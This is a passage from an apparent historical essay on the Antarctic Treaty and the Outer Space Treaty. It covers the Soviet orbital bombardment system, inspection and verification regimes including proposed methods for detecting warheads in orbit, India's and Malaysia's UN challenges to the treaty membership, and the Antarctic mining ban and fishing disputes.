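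### Why Washington did not protest

The treaty bans states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the earth". McNamara argued that the Soviet missile did not break this rule because it would not complete an orbit. A system that circled the Earth several times before attacking, which The Space Review calls a multiple orbit bombardment system, would have broken it. McNamara thought such a system unlikely, because the extra orbits would give more warning and expose the weapon to attack.

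Edward Welsh, who ran the president's space council, objected the next day that the treaty does not mention a full orbit. He argued that an object is in orbit as soon as it is high and fast enough to go all the way round, even if it is brought down early. Welsh was right about the physics. In a statement drafted for a senator, Keeny answered that the negotiators had wanted to stop governments from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, and had not meant to cover missiles that would carry warheads only in war.

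The administration could call the tests legal without McNamara's argument, because it had no evidence that any of the missiles had carried a nuclear warhead, and Welsh agreed that an unarmed one was legal. In a cable to American embassies, held in the LBJ Library file, the State Department went further and said that even a test with a live warhead would be legal if the missile came down before completing an orbit. It added that the United States would not feel constrained by the treaty if it ever wanted such a weapon, so Washington was protecting its own freedom as well as excusing Moscow.

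Keeny also worried about the treaty, which had been in force for less than a month. He warned that if the United States made a charge it could not prove, Moscow could accuse it of using the treaty for political advantage, and other governments would take the treaty less seriously. A formal charge would also have helped the administration's critics at home. In his Senate speech *The Orbital Bombing System*, Thurmond cited McNamara's announcement as a reason to aim the planned American missile defence at the Soviet Union instead of China.

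The Soviet Union stopped testing the weapon in 1971 and kept the nuclear warheads in separate storage until 1972. Buono cites a 1991 report by the Russian missile forces which suggests that the programme slowed because the United States had no effective missile defence for the weapon to get around. If that is right, the treaty had little to do with the decision.

Soviet leaders funded three FOBS designs, which counts against the sceptics' premise that orbit was seen as useless for delivering bombs. But FOBS supports their conclusion that the superpowers gave up nothing they wanted, because both governments read the treaty as letting the Soviets keep the orbital weapon they wanted.

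### Which bans cost the superpowers something

The table sorts the bans by how much the superpowers gave up under each. It includes the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in space, because the Outer Space Treaty built on it.

| Ban | What the superpowers gave up | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Military bases in Antarctica | A useless thing | War plans that relied on Antarctic bases |
| Nuclear explosions in Antarctica | A doubtful option | A request from an American or Soviet agency to carry one out |
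| New territorial claims in Antarctica | A wanted thing, for the United States | Papers showing that Eisenhower never meant to act on the 1957 decision |
| Nuclear tests in space | A wanted thing | Proof that both militaries had finished the tests they needed by the end of 1962 |
| Nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | A doubtful option | A funded programme, or a decision that the weapons had no use at all |
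| Military bases on the Moon | A doubtful option in 1959, nearly useless by 1966 | A serious request for money in the mid-1960s |
| National claims on the Moon | A doubtful option, since nobody knew who would land first | Instructions to a crew to claim its landing site |

The superpowers did ban some useful things, contrary to what the sceptics say. But neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty is known to have stopped a weapon that either government had decided to build. The clearest sacrifices were a territorial claim that the American government had come to doubt, and nuclear tests of a kind that had damaged the testers' own satellites.

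The ban on stationing weapons in orbit is the case where it is hardest to tell whether either superpower gave up something it wanted, because the most useful records are closed or missing. Most of the Air Force's studies of orbital weapons are still secret. If they show that the Air Force asked for money to build one and the White House refused because of the negotiations, the United States gave up more than a doubtful option. The Soviet design files for the three orbital missiles might show whether engineers proposed a version that would stay in orbit. If the engineers did, the minutes of the meeting that rejected it would show whether Soviet leaders were thinking of the 1963 resolution, the weapon's cost or its accuracy.

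## Why Antarctica got inspections and orbit did not

A government that gives up a weapon usually wants to know that its rival has too. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could inspect the other's Antarctic stations without warning. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons from orbit but gave no one the right to look inside satellites.

### How inspection works in Antarctica

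Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty provides several ways to check what other countries are doing:

- Each consultative party may appoint observers from among its own nationals. It tells the other parties their names but does not need their approval.
- Observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may enter every station and examine its equipment, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there.
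- The parties may also observe any area from the air. Australia did this in 2010 at Molodezhnaya, a Russian station, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.
- Every party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations, and any soldiers or military equipment it plans to bring.

The observers work for their own governments because the United States insisted on it. American officials had struggled to run inspections jointly with other countries during the Korean War, according to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by a former State Department official who led an inspection in 2020.

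The Soviet Union had long refused to let inspectors onto its own territory. *The Continued Entanglement* (Blount, 2026) gives this as the reason Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Its reasons for accepting inspectors in Antarctica have to be inferred, but the risk was small. Soviet stations there did research, so a visitor could learn nothing about the missiles it kept secret at home. The land was not Soviet territory, and Moscow gained the right to check every Western station. It also had little choice if it wanted a treaty, since the United States would not sign without an effective right of inspection.

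American officials hoped that inspections in Antarctica would make the Soviet Union more willing to accept them elsewhere. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that they would provide "practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection". The Antarctic agreement had little effect on the test ban talks, where in 1963 the two sides still could not agree on inspections.

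New Zealand made the first inspection that year, visiting two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States inspected several stations in 1964, two of them Soviet. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American team to remember that every country working in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The inspecting governments published their findings, and CSIS mentions no violation in these early visits. Because an American ally had inspected American stations first, the Soviet Union probably found it harder to treat a visit to its own stations as an accusation.

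By early 2024, governments had carried out 60 inspections, the latest ending in February 2020. The United States had made 17 of them. Britain had made only eight but had visited 138 sites, more than any other country. China had made two, in 1990 and 2015. Russia joined the United States for two in 2012, but CSIS thinks Soviet opposition to inspection in general had made Moscow reluctant to use its rights. Most claimant states inspect mainly the areas they claim.

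The American inspection of 2020 shows what a visit involves. The United States gave the other parties the inspectors' names in December 2019, but not their destinations. It did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area, about the visit. The stations got about 36 hours' notice before the team reached the first of them, a courtesy the treaty does not require. The team saw all of the South Korean and Italian stations and one that China was building, and found no weapons or military equipment. Soldiers were working at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty allows if their work is peaceful.

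The parties have been less careful about giving advance notice. In 2023, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report every year for the previous ten years, and China had filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any party reports the military personnel and equipment it plans to bring, although the treaty requires this. Inspectors therefore have less information when deciding where to go.

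### Visits to the Moon, but not to satellites

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit each other's stations, equipment and spacecraft on the Moon and other celestial bodies, provided they give notice and allow visits in return. The United States accepted these terms in 1966. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, American officials believed that any attempt to use the terms to avoid inspection would be obvious.

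Before it had landed anyone on the Moon, NASA considered how its astronauts might inspect a base there. It expected that they could land only near the lunar equator and travel only about half a mile from their craft. A satellite orbiting the Moon, however, could photograph any spot on the surface and show details a foot across. No country has yet built a base on the Moon.

The treaty gives no right to inspect anything in orbit. When Eisenhower proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space in 1960, he asked for verification through the United Nations. According to Porteous, the committee that reviewed the question for Kennedy in 1962 had two objections to inspection. Foreign inspectors might discover what American spy satellites could do, at a time when even the existence of the office that ran them was secret. The United States also had no way to detect a warhead in orbit, although an inspector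 might find one before launch.

Neither superpower proposed access to satellites in the 1966 negotiations. American delegates had instructions to abandon the talks if access became a requirement. The United States had spent years criticising Soviet secrecy, but it was just as unwilling to admit inspectors where it had something important to hide.

### What the superpowers used instead

Each government had to check compliance with the ban using its own sensors, known as national technical means. A rocket launch is hard to hide, and in a February 1967 memorandum the Pentagon expressed "a very high confidence" that the United States would detect any satellite at launch. Radars could then track it. But the Pentagon acknowledged in the same memorandum that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

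American officials looked for ways to examine other countries' satellites up close. Government lawyers argued that the treaty allowed this if it did not interfere harmfully with peaceful activity. The Pentagon pointed out that NASA's Gemini missions had shown that crewed spacecraft could meet satellites in orbit, but NASA warned that a suspicious satellite might carry a booby trap. An unmanned system called Program 922 might have carried detectors for nuclear material, but the government cut its funding during the Vietnam War and it never flew.

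Reconnaissance satellites could photograph the factories and launch sites that a large force of orbiting weapons would need, though they could not see inside another satellite. They also made later agreements possible. Blount points out that they let each side count the other's missiles without sending in inspectors, to which the Soviets objected. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed to verify compliance by national technical means, such as satellites, and not to interfere with each other's. Neither could be sure what a given satellite did, so each had to treat almost any satellite as protected. In *Space and Verification*, a study from the US Air Force Academy's Eisenhower Center, Roger Harrison concludes that these promises shaped conduct in orbit more than the Outer Space Treaty did.

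### What the Senate heard in 1967

At the Senate hearings in March and April 1967, senators asked whether the United States could inspect other countries' satellites for nuclear weapons, and were told it could not. Cyrus Vance of the Defense Department conceded that a few Soviet weapons might go undetected, but argued that so few would not matter. *The Province of All Mankind* adds that the ability to detect such weapons was growing, and cites the Vela satellites as an example. However, those satellites were built to detect nuclear explosions, so they could help check the test ban but could not find an undetonated warhead.

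Officials had already worked out Vance's argument in private. In a December 1966 memorandum, they wrote that one weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance. To gain a real advantage, the Soviet Union would need many weapons and a large organisation to support them, which would be extremely hard to hide. The United States therefore needed only to notice such a programme in time to respond.

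General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported the treaty but called for "intensified U.S. efforts to develop capabilities to detect and verify" nuclear weapons in orbit, in testimony that Thurmond later quoted in the Senate. Wheeler also wanted more work on anti-satellite weapons. The Joint Chiefs had warned in September 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. The Space Review suggests that they may have stressed this partly to win support for the Air Force's planned crewed space station. The warning was still accurate, and Vance did not dispute it.

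### How much checking is enough

Vance and Wheeler could agree on the facts and still want different things because a check can miss a few weapons without consequence or miss enough to change the outcome of a war. How reliable a check must be depends on how many undetected weapons it would take to change that outcome.

Suppose, for illustration, that American sensors have a 5 per cent chance of identifying any one warhead hidden in orbit, independently of the others. The chance of identifying at least one of *n* warheads is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

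| Warheads hidden in orbit (invented figures) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

This poor check would almost certainly expose the Soviet Union in time if it needed 100 warheads to gain an advantage, but would nearly always fail if it needed only one. The example overstates the chance of detection in one respect, because a disguise that fooled the sensors once would probably fool them again. But it also leaves out the factories, crews and launches that would make a large programme easier to notice.

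According to Porteous, one of Kennedy's advisers had similarly thought there would be reason to worry "if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit". In 1963 Rusk also acknowledged that unforeseen events might one day make further assurance desirable.

This reasoning explains why the United States could accept a ban on orbital weapons without inspection, but not why it insisted on inspection in Antarctica, where a few hidden weapons would have mattered even less. It wanted a precedent for inspection, and neither superpower gave up much by letting inspectors into its research stations. Letting them examine a spy satellite, however, would have exposed one of the United States' most valuable secrets.

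### Looking for a single warhead

In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Vladimir Putin denied. Huber (2026) notes in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* that one explosion would immediately affect about a fifth of the region where low satellites orbit, and that trapped radiation could damage more of them for months or years. Vance's argument does not work for such weapons, because hundreds would not be needed and missing even one could be disastrous.

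In September 2025, Porteous proposed a new system of checks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Governments would agree on how closely an inspecting satellite may approach another and by what path. They would set standards for sensors that can detect a warhead without revealing anything else on board. They would also announce in advance any spacecraft carrying a reactor or other nuclear power source, since these could cause false alarms. Porteous hopes the many countries and companies that depend on satellites will support the plan, and thinks the remaining obstacles are political, not technical.

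That may be too optimistic, because the methods physicists have published since then exist only as calculations and simulations. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, proposes using the natural radiation around the Earth to detect a thermonuclear weapon on a satellite. Fast protons trapped in the planet's magnetic field would strike the weapon's uranium and knock out neutrons. A detector about 30 centimetres across, carried on a nearby satellite, would count the neutrons. Thin diamond plates would identify protons and electrons so that the detector could ignore them. Two layers of sensors would show each neutron's direction, to distinguish neutrons coming from the suspect satellite from those rising from the Earth's atmosphere.

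The signal would be very weak. At four kilometres, the detector would register about five neutrons in a week, enough for a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. A single neutron can count as evidence only if the detector has excluded neutrons from other sources. Danagoulian chose an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where fast protons are plentiful, and did not study whether shielding could hide the weapon.

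When *Nature* published the paper in July 2026, the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis said in Scientific American's *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays* that he thought the method could work in theory. But he pointed out that four kilometres is extremely close in space, and that following another country's satellite for a week could have political consequences. Danagoulian had already addressed the distance by listing American and Russian satellites that had come within four to twelve kilometres of others without causing a serious crisis.

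Huber addresses the harder problem of finding a warhead hidden among thousands of similar satellites, using SpaceX's 7,852 working Starlink satellites as the example. An inspecting satellite would fire a narrow beam of gamma rays at each one. The beam would split uranium or plutonium atoms in a warhead and release neutrons, and the explosive around the core would slow many of them. An ordinary Starlink satellite gives off almost no slow neutrons, so their presence would suggest a weapon. The beam would add less than 1 per cent to the radiation a satellite receives naturally in five years.

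Checking every satellite within five years, with a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead, would take 69 inspecting satellites of the simplest design. Checking a random tenth would take 17. A government that hid five warheads would then face a 37 per cent risk of discovery. That implies a risk of about 9 per cent for a government that hid just one, which is the threat that now worries governments most. The plan also needs a laser that nobody has yet made ready for space, and the owners of the inspected satellites would have to agree to repeated close approaches.

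Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 doubted that any one method would be enough. Their report, the Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), favours combining launch-site inspections, close approaches in orbit, radiation sensors and commercial tracking data. It recommends developing these methods through practice instead of reopening the treaty, as well as protecting satellites against radiation and preparing to replace them quickly. If one explosion did less damage, a government would have less reason to hide a warhead in orbit, and other governments could accept less certain verification.

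## India, Malaysia and the challenge to the treaty's exclusive membership

From 1961 to 1977 the only consultative parties were the twelve states that had written the Antarctic Treaty, so most of the world's governments had no part in running the continent. India had tried unsuccessfully to get the United Nations General Assembly to take up Antarctica in 1956 and 1958, before the treaty existed, and Malaysia succeeded in doing so in 1983.

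### What India asked for in 1956

On 17 February 1956 Arthur Lall, India's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to put Antarctica on the agenda of that year's General Assembly. Krishna Menon, an anti-colonial campaigner whom Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had given a senior role in Indian diplomacy, was the leading figure behind the request. Lall's letter gave no reasons, but he told other Commonwealth delegates that some form of United Nations trusteeship was possible, and admitted to an American official that the idea came from India's wish to play a larger part in the Assembly than it had the year before.

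India dropped the idea of trusteeship within about a week. In the Wilson Center's *Telegram, from Foreign Secretary to Indian Embassies, 'The Question of Antarctica'* (1956), it then argued that Antarctica might become a battlefield, that atomic explosions there might harm the climate of the whole world, and that governments might face major conflicts later if they let matters drift. India said it had no wish to "censure anyone or take sides" over territorial claims.

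People outside India also feared nuclear tests. According to *Cold Calculations*, rumours had circulated for weeks in Brazil, Chile and elsewhere that Britain and the United States meant to test hydrogen bombs in Antarctica, and a retired Chilean colonel warned that this would "contaminate all of Chile". Neither Britain nor the United States had such plans. British scientists ridiculed the Indian worry that a bomb could blow off the ice cap. But British officials would not promise India that there would be no tests, because Britain might one day want to conduct one in Antarctica.

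### How the claimants stopped the debate

Chile objected to any debate. The Wilson Center's *Message from Buenos Aires to Ministry of External Affairs, External Publicity Division* (1956) reports that the Santiago newspaper *La Nación* complained that a trusteeship would imply that "these are territories under discussion". Argentina took the same view. Britain had always refused to let the United Nations supervise territory it considered its own, and feared that a debate would help the Soviet Union gain a say in Antarctica. British officials also pointed out that trusteeships existed to protect local inhabitants, and Antarctica had none. Australia and New Zealand resented that India had not consulted them. Norway lobbied the other Scandinavian governments, and France opposed the idea more quietly.

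Not every politician in the claimant states agreed. According to the United Nations record, a delegate in a 1983 debate recalled that Walter Nash of New Zealand had suggested a form of United Nations trusteeship for Antarctica in 1956. The delegate called Nash prime minister, but he was leader of the opposition in 1956. He became prime minister in December 1957, a month before New Zealand urged Washington to invite the Soviet Union to a conference.

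The superpowers were less hostile to a debate than the claimants were. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to avoid being left out of decisions on Antarctica, so it had nothing to lose from a debate, and other governments expected it to vote for one. The United States was undecided. A debate would expose the quarrel between Argentina, Britain and Chile, all American allies, but it might also force them to settle it. American officials also did not want to offend India.

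Britain needed Indian support over Cyprus, so it left Argentina and Chile to lead the opposition. In September the Latin American delegations authorised their chair, Ambassador Trujillo of Ecuador, to tell Lall that all twenty of them would vote against putting the item on the agenda. India seemed ready to withdraw it, but changed its mind when Trujillo announced the delegations' decision to the press. On 5 November the State Department told its mission in New York that the United States would also vote against India, largely because it needed Latin American votes on other matters.

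Menon withdrew the item on 14 November. He said the crises over Suez and Hungary had left the Assembly with a heavy agenda, and that India was not abandoning the subject. Suez did occupy most of his attention by then, but India also faced a likely defeat.

### India's second attempt

In May 1958, the United States invited eleven governments to an Antarctic conference but did not invite India, which received a copy of the American note only through the British government. Dutt (1958), in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Note from the United States*, called this "rather extraordinary" and supposed that Washington did not want to recognise that India had any interest in Antarctica. In June, after Moscow asked informally how India would feel about an invitation, Dutt proposed going back to the General Assembly instead.

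In *The Question of Antarctica*, Lall (1958) submitted the new request on 15 July. He wanted the Assembly to call on all states to use the continent solely for peaceful purposes and to keep existing tensions out of it. He wrote that states could do this "without any nation renouncing such rights as it may claim", but insisted that only the world community as a whole could take such a step.

The 1959 treaty met India's stated aims on peaceful use and on claims. This does not prove that India influenced the text, since Eisenhower had already proposed peaceful use in May and Chile had been advocating a standstill on claims since 1948. The main disagreement was about who should decide. Dutt (1959), *Telegram from Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to the India Embassy*, instructs India's ambassador in Buenos Aires to argue that countries without IGY research in Antarctica could also have a direct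 interest in it. The archive dates the telegram to July 1959, but it mentions the 1956 attempt and not the 1958 one, so Dutt probably sent it in July 1958, the day before Lall's letter.

By then the United States and the eleven governments it had invited were already meeting in Washington, and India found less sympathy than in 1956. When the Assembly settled its agenda that autumn, its president announced that India did not wish to press the item "for this session, at least", according to the United Nations record. India considered the subject again in August 1959. *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Antarctica* (1959) advised against raising it because doing so would needlessly antagonise Chile and Argentina.

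### Whether the threat of a UN debate hastened the treaty

Howkins (2008), in *Defending polar empire*, argues that the opposition to India's proposal mattered more than the proposal. Britain, Argentina and Chile were in a bitter dispute over the Antarctic Peninsula, yet they worked together to keep the continent off the agenda. Howkins regards this cooperation as an important precedent for the treaty. He adds that Latin American opposition helped prevent an anti-imperial coalition from forming over Antarctica.

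The three countries' cooperation against India in 1956 was a precedent for the treaty, but a limited one. They had already been agreeing since the late 1940s to restrict the movement of warships in the area, so they were used to cooperating. To stop India they only had to vote the same way, whereas the treaty required each of them to accept limits on what it could do on land it considered its own.

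Officials in Washington also worried about a debate. Early in 1958, Paul Daniels and the intelligence agencies both warned that an American territorial claim might cause one. But the National Security Council had approved a claim in June 1957, seven months after Menon withdrew his item, so India's first attempt had not led the Americans directly towards a treaty. India's second attempt came after they had sent the invitations. The end of the IGY and the presence of Soviet stations explain the timing better.

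India's proposals had more effect on the form of the agreement. They gave the United States another reason to include the Soviet Union in the talks, since the Soviets could have supported a United Nations debate if they had been excluded. They also gave the claimants a reason to prefer a conference of twelve, where each could block the result, to the General Assembly, where they might lose a vote.

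### Malaysia's case against the treaty

The General Assembly did not debate Antarctica for more than two decades after the treaty. In 1982 the consultative parties began private negotiations on mining there. That same year, governments completed the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which made the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". Under this principle no state may own the resource, and an international authority manages it for the benefit of all countries.

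In September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that uninhabited lands belonged to the international community. He wanted the countries claiming them to hand them over to the UN or hold them in trust for everyone. Padden (2022) notes in *Does Space Law Prevent Patterns of Antarctic Imperialism in Outer Space?* that Mahathir called the treaty system colonialist. In 1983 Malaysia, together with Antigua and Barbuda, put the "Question of Antarctica" on the Assembly's agenda.

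The first objection from Malaysia and its supporters was that most countries had never agreed to the arrangement. Many members of the United Nations were still colonies in 1959. In 1984 the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda, which had been independent for only three years, told the First Committee that former colonies had had "neither the opportunity nor the sovereign competence" to take part. According to the United Nations record, he called it unjust to expect them to abide by decisions made without them.

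The research required for a vote was also expensive, and few developing countries could afford a polar station or a ship that could work in ice. Padden cites the Indian scholar Sanjay Chaturvedi, who argues that a system built around science discriminates against non-Western states with less scientific capacity.

South Africa's membership embarrassed the treaty's other members. The General Assembly had refused to seat its delegation since 1974 because of apartheid, but as one of the treaty's twelve original members, South Africa kept a vote on Antarctica that nearly every African government lacked. The talks on minerals made all these complaints more urgent. If anyone found oil or metals worth extracting, a small group that included South Africa would already have written the rules on who could mine them and who would profit.

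The critics did not agree on what should replace the treaty. In October 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* reported that Malaysia and most other developing countries did not claim that Antarctica was the common heritage of mankind, a milder position than Mahathir's the year before. Antigua and Barbuda did not expect the members to abandon the treaty. In 1989, according to the United Nations record, a speaker asked for better access to information and for links with United Nations agencies. But in a later debate, Tanzania still hoped to make Antarctica the common heritage of mankind (United Nations, 1994). Demands for information were easier to meet than demands for common ownership, so the members could satisfy some critics but not others.

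### The members' reply and the boycott

The members answered that the treaty was open to any state in the United Nations, and that any country could earn a vote through research. They also said that the treaty worked, since rival states had kept weapons off the continent, inspected each other's stations and stopped fighting over the peninsula. In a 1991 declaration that Beck quotes, the members still described themselves as "proud of their achievements".

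The best argument of the treaty's defenders was that ending it could restart the competition for territory. The seven claimant states had signed because the treaty protected their legal positions, and they were unlikely to give those up to the United Nations. If the critics had ended the treaty without winning over the claimants, its freeze on claims would have ended too, and each claimant could again have tried to strengthen its title by occupying land.

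The argument about openness was weaker. Sixteen states had votes in late 1983, but about a dozen more had joined the treaty without getting a vote. Until that year, these non-voting members could not attend the consultative meetings. A developing country that joined would have taken on the treaty's obligations without learning what the voting members were saying about minerals.

At first the two sides compromised, and the Assembly adopted its 1983 and 1984 resolutions on Antarctica without a vote. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General for a study of the continent. The compromise broke down in 1985, when Malaysia and its supporters wanted more information about the minerals talks and urged the consultative parties to exclude South Africa from their meetings. Most of the treaty's members refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica from then until 1993.

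The boycott let the resolutions pass easily but greatly reduced their effect. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, and the governments that ran Antarctica had made clear that they did not accept the resolutions' authority over the continent. Those governments could not easily have removed South Africa even if they had wanted to. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and decisions needed the approval of every consultative party, including South Africa. South Africa still had its vote when apartheid ended in 1994. That year the Assembly went back to adopting its Antarctic resolution without a vote.

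### How the membership grew

The consultative parties began to admit other countries before Malaysia's campaign, but admission became faster once it had started.

| | Joined the treaty | Gained a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1961 | 1977 |
| West Germany | 1979 | 1981 |
| Brazil | 1975 | 1983 |
| India | August 1983 | September 1983 |
| China | June 1983 | 1985 |
| Malaysia | 2011 | No vote on joining |

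India received its vote less than a month after joining the treaty, whereas Poland had waited sixteen years. India did not yet have a permanent station, but the members accepted its expeditions as enough to qualify. Brazil received its vote on the same day, about a week before the Assembly session at which Malaysia raised the question of Antarctica. The timing suggests that the members wanted large developing countries on their side before the debate began.

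Padden goes further, writing that the invitation to become a consultative party pressured India into dropping its call to decolonise Antarctica. But India had stopped pressing the matter at the United Nations in 1958, a quarter of a century before the invitation. Its first expedition left in December 1981, nine months before Mahathir's speech, so it was already moving towards membership for reasons of its own. Gaining a vote in the treaty's meetings could still have discouraged India from joining Malaysia's campaign.

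From 1983 the consultative parties also let other treaty members attend their meetings as observers, and during the 1980s they published more of their documents and sent reports to the United Nations. Beck says they tried to ensure that the system responded to outside challenges to its validity.

*The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* traces Malaysia's shift between 1982 and 2004 from challenging the treaty system to working with its members, and attributes the country's position to both domestic politics and foreign interests. Mahathir, who had begun the campaign, eventually recommended that Malaysia join. According to Padden, Malaysian criticism moved from privilege and colonialism to environmental protection, and the country started its own Antarctic research. The Assembly began to take up the question only every three years, last debated it in 2005 and then let the item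 lapse.

### Whether admission answered the critics

Malaysia's campaign probably sped up the admission of new voting members and made the treaty system less secretive. It did not change the rule that newcomers must do research in Antarctica to get a vote, or give the United Nations any authority over the continent.

Once India, Brazil and China were admitted, they no longer had reason to complain that a few states were governing Antarctica without them. They could now block any decision they disliked, a power they did not have in the General Assembly. Their entry also deprived Malaysia of the allies who could have helped it most. India had raised the subject long before Malaysia and had great influence among former colonies, but as a consultative party it benefited from the rules Malaysia was attacking.

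Malaysia's later change of mind is harder to dismiss as the members giving a critic benefits to end its criticism. It joined 28 years after it first raised the question, and received no vote. The minerals dispute had also become less urgent by then, because the members had abandoned their minerals convention and banned mining, so there were no profits to share.

Padden reports the criticism that the treaty rewarded colonialism by freezing territorial claims when it could have abolished them. Claimant states have continued to act as owners. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to Antarctica in 1978 so that her child would be born there, and Britain named part of its sector Queen Elizabeth Land in 2012. Admitting more countries could not settle this objection, because every state that joins must accept the freeze. Antigua and Barbuda's complaint about consent still applies to any country that cannot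 afford an Antarctic research programme.

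## How the treaties have held as Antarctica and space gained value

In 1959 no company was drilling for oil in Antarctica, and in 1967 only three countries had launched a satellite. Since then fishing fleets, cruise ships and seismic survey ships have moved into Antarctic waters, and armies and companies now depend on satellites. Governments now have more to gain from breaking the rules, or from reading them narrowly.

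### From a mining code to a mining ban

The Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals. Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, suggests that the negotiators left them out because mining there seemed so unlikely. Geologists had found deposits during the IGY, but none large enough to mine profitably. In 1973 the drilling ship Glomar Challenger found ethane and methane in the Ross Sea, the first major evidence of usable petroleum. Four years later the consultative parties agreed to hold off exploration and mining until they had settled rules, which they negotiated from 1982 to 1988 despite Malaysia's objections.

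The resulting minerals convention banned mining in Antarctica except in areas the parties chose to open. A commission would first decide whether to open an area, considering the likely environmental damage. A committee of ten states, including any that claimed the area, would then accept or reject mining there.

This design let each claimant state block the whole convention. The convention could enter into force only when enough states had joined to fill every committee, and the committee for the Australian sector could not be formed without Australia.

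On 22 May 1989 Australia refused to sign the convention. The Australian Government's *Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1989) conceded that the convention was much better than no rules, but argued that stronger protection was desirable and possible. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, had expressed reservations on television the month before, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates 'Wilderness' Status for Antarctica*. In August he and the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, jointly proposed a ban on mining, which they considered incompatible with protecting a fragile region that scientists needed for monitoring global change. Two accidents earlier that year had made the danger easy to imagine. The Argentine supply ship Bahía Paraíso had spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled oil in Alaska. New Zealand, whose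 official had drafted the convention, set ratification aside in February 1990.

The convention on mining in Antarctica failed when claimant states turned against it. The Strategist's *The Moon’s Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024) instead credits the United Nations, because the General Assembly called for a halt to the talks in 1986. But the parties kept negotiating and finished the convention in 1988.

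The parties negotiated a replacement, the Madrid Protocol, in less than a year. According to the Australian Government, the last obstacle was the question of when a party could withdraw, and President George H. W. Bush accepted a compromise on it. The parties adopted the protocol on 4 October 1991, and it entered into force in 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

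The mining ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it ends in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that until then, only a unanimous decision of the consultative parties can lift it. After that, any of them may call a review conference, which can propose a change by majority. The change would take effect only if three quarters of the consultative parties ratified it, including every state that had a vote in 1991, and if rules for controlling mining were in force. Australia or France could therefore still block mining after 2048.

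High prices or better technology have not yet tested the mining ban. Rothwell reports that the general view in the 1980s was still that the reserves were small and mining would be unprofitable. When governments gave up mining in 1991, they gave up an option of doubtful value, much as they had with civilian nuclear explosions in 1959.

### Fishing, penguins and tourists

Fishing is a better test, because fleets already make money from it. A commission created by a separate 1980 convention regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean and, like the consultative meetings, acts only by consensus. Walters (2025), in *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*, reports that every year since 2018, China and Russia have vetoed a marine reserve proposed by Argentina and Chile off the Antarctic Peninsula. Ukraine accuses Russia of arresting a marine biologist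 from the Ukrainian delegation for opposing Russian fishing plans.

In 2026, the commission failed for the tenth year in a row to create a new reserve (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). The talks, held in Hobart in October, also ended without revised fishing rules, while pressure to expand the harvest was growing (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*).

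Krill are small crustaceans at the base of the Antarctic food chain. In 2024 China and Russia blocked the renewal of a measure that had spread the krill catch over several areas. Boats then took a record catch in waters where whales feed, and in August 2025 the commission closed the season early for the first time. Several parties at the 2025 consultative meeting expressed concern at the "highest krill catch in the region for decades", according to minutes quoted by Daily Maverick (2026).

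The krill measure and the mining ban show that requiring consensus can either weaken or protect a rule. The mining ban has no end date, so a state that dislikes it needs everyone else's consent to remove it. The krill measure had to be renewed, so two states could end it by refusing to renew it.

The consensus requirement has also blocked new protection on land. At the 2026 consultative meeting in Hiroshima, most parties wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, a month after the International Union for Conservation of Nature had declared it endangered. China called the step premature and Russia supported China, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). The parties agreed only to keep monitoring the penguins and to use existing tools.

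The Antarctic Treaty parties have made slow progress on tourism too. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2025), on the consultative meeting in Milan, puts the number of visitors in the 2024–25 season at about 118,000. At the Hiroshima meeting, the parties were still working on a general framework for regulating tourism. An annex to the Madrid Protocol on liability for environmental emergencies, which they completed in 2005, has not entered into force.

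Routine work continues, however. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) reports that the Hiroshima meeting created two specially protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen others. The parties also welcomed a report on American inspections that January, which included Russian and Chinese stations even though the war in Ukraine was in its fourth year.

### Russian surveys for oil and gas

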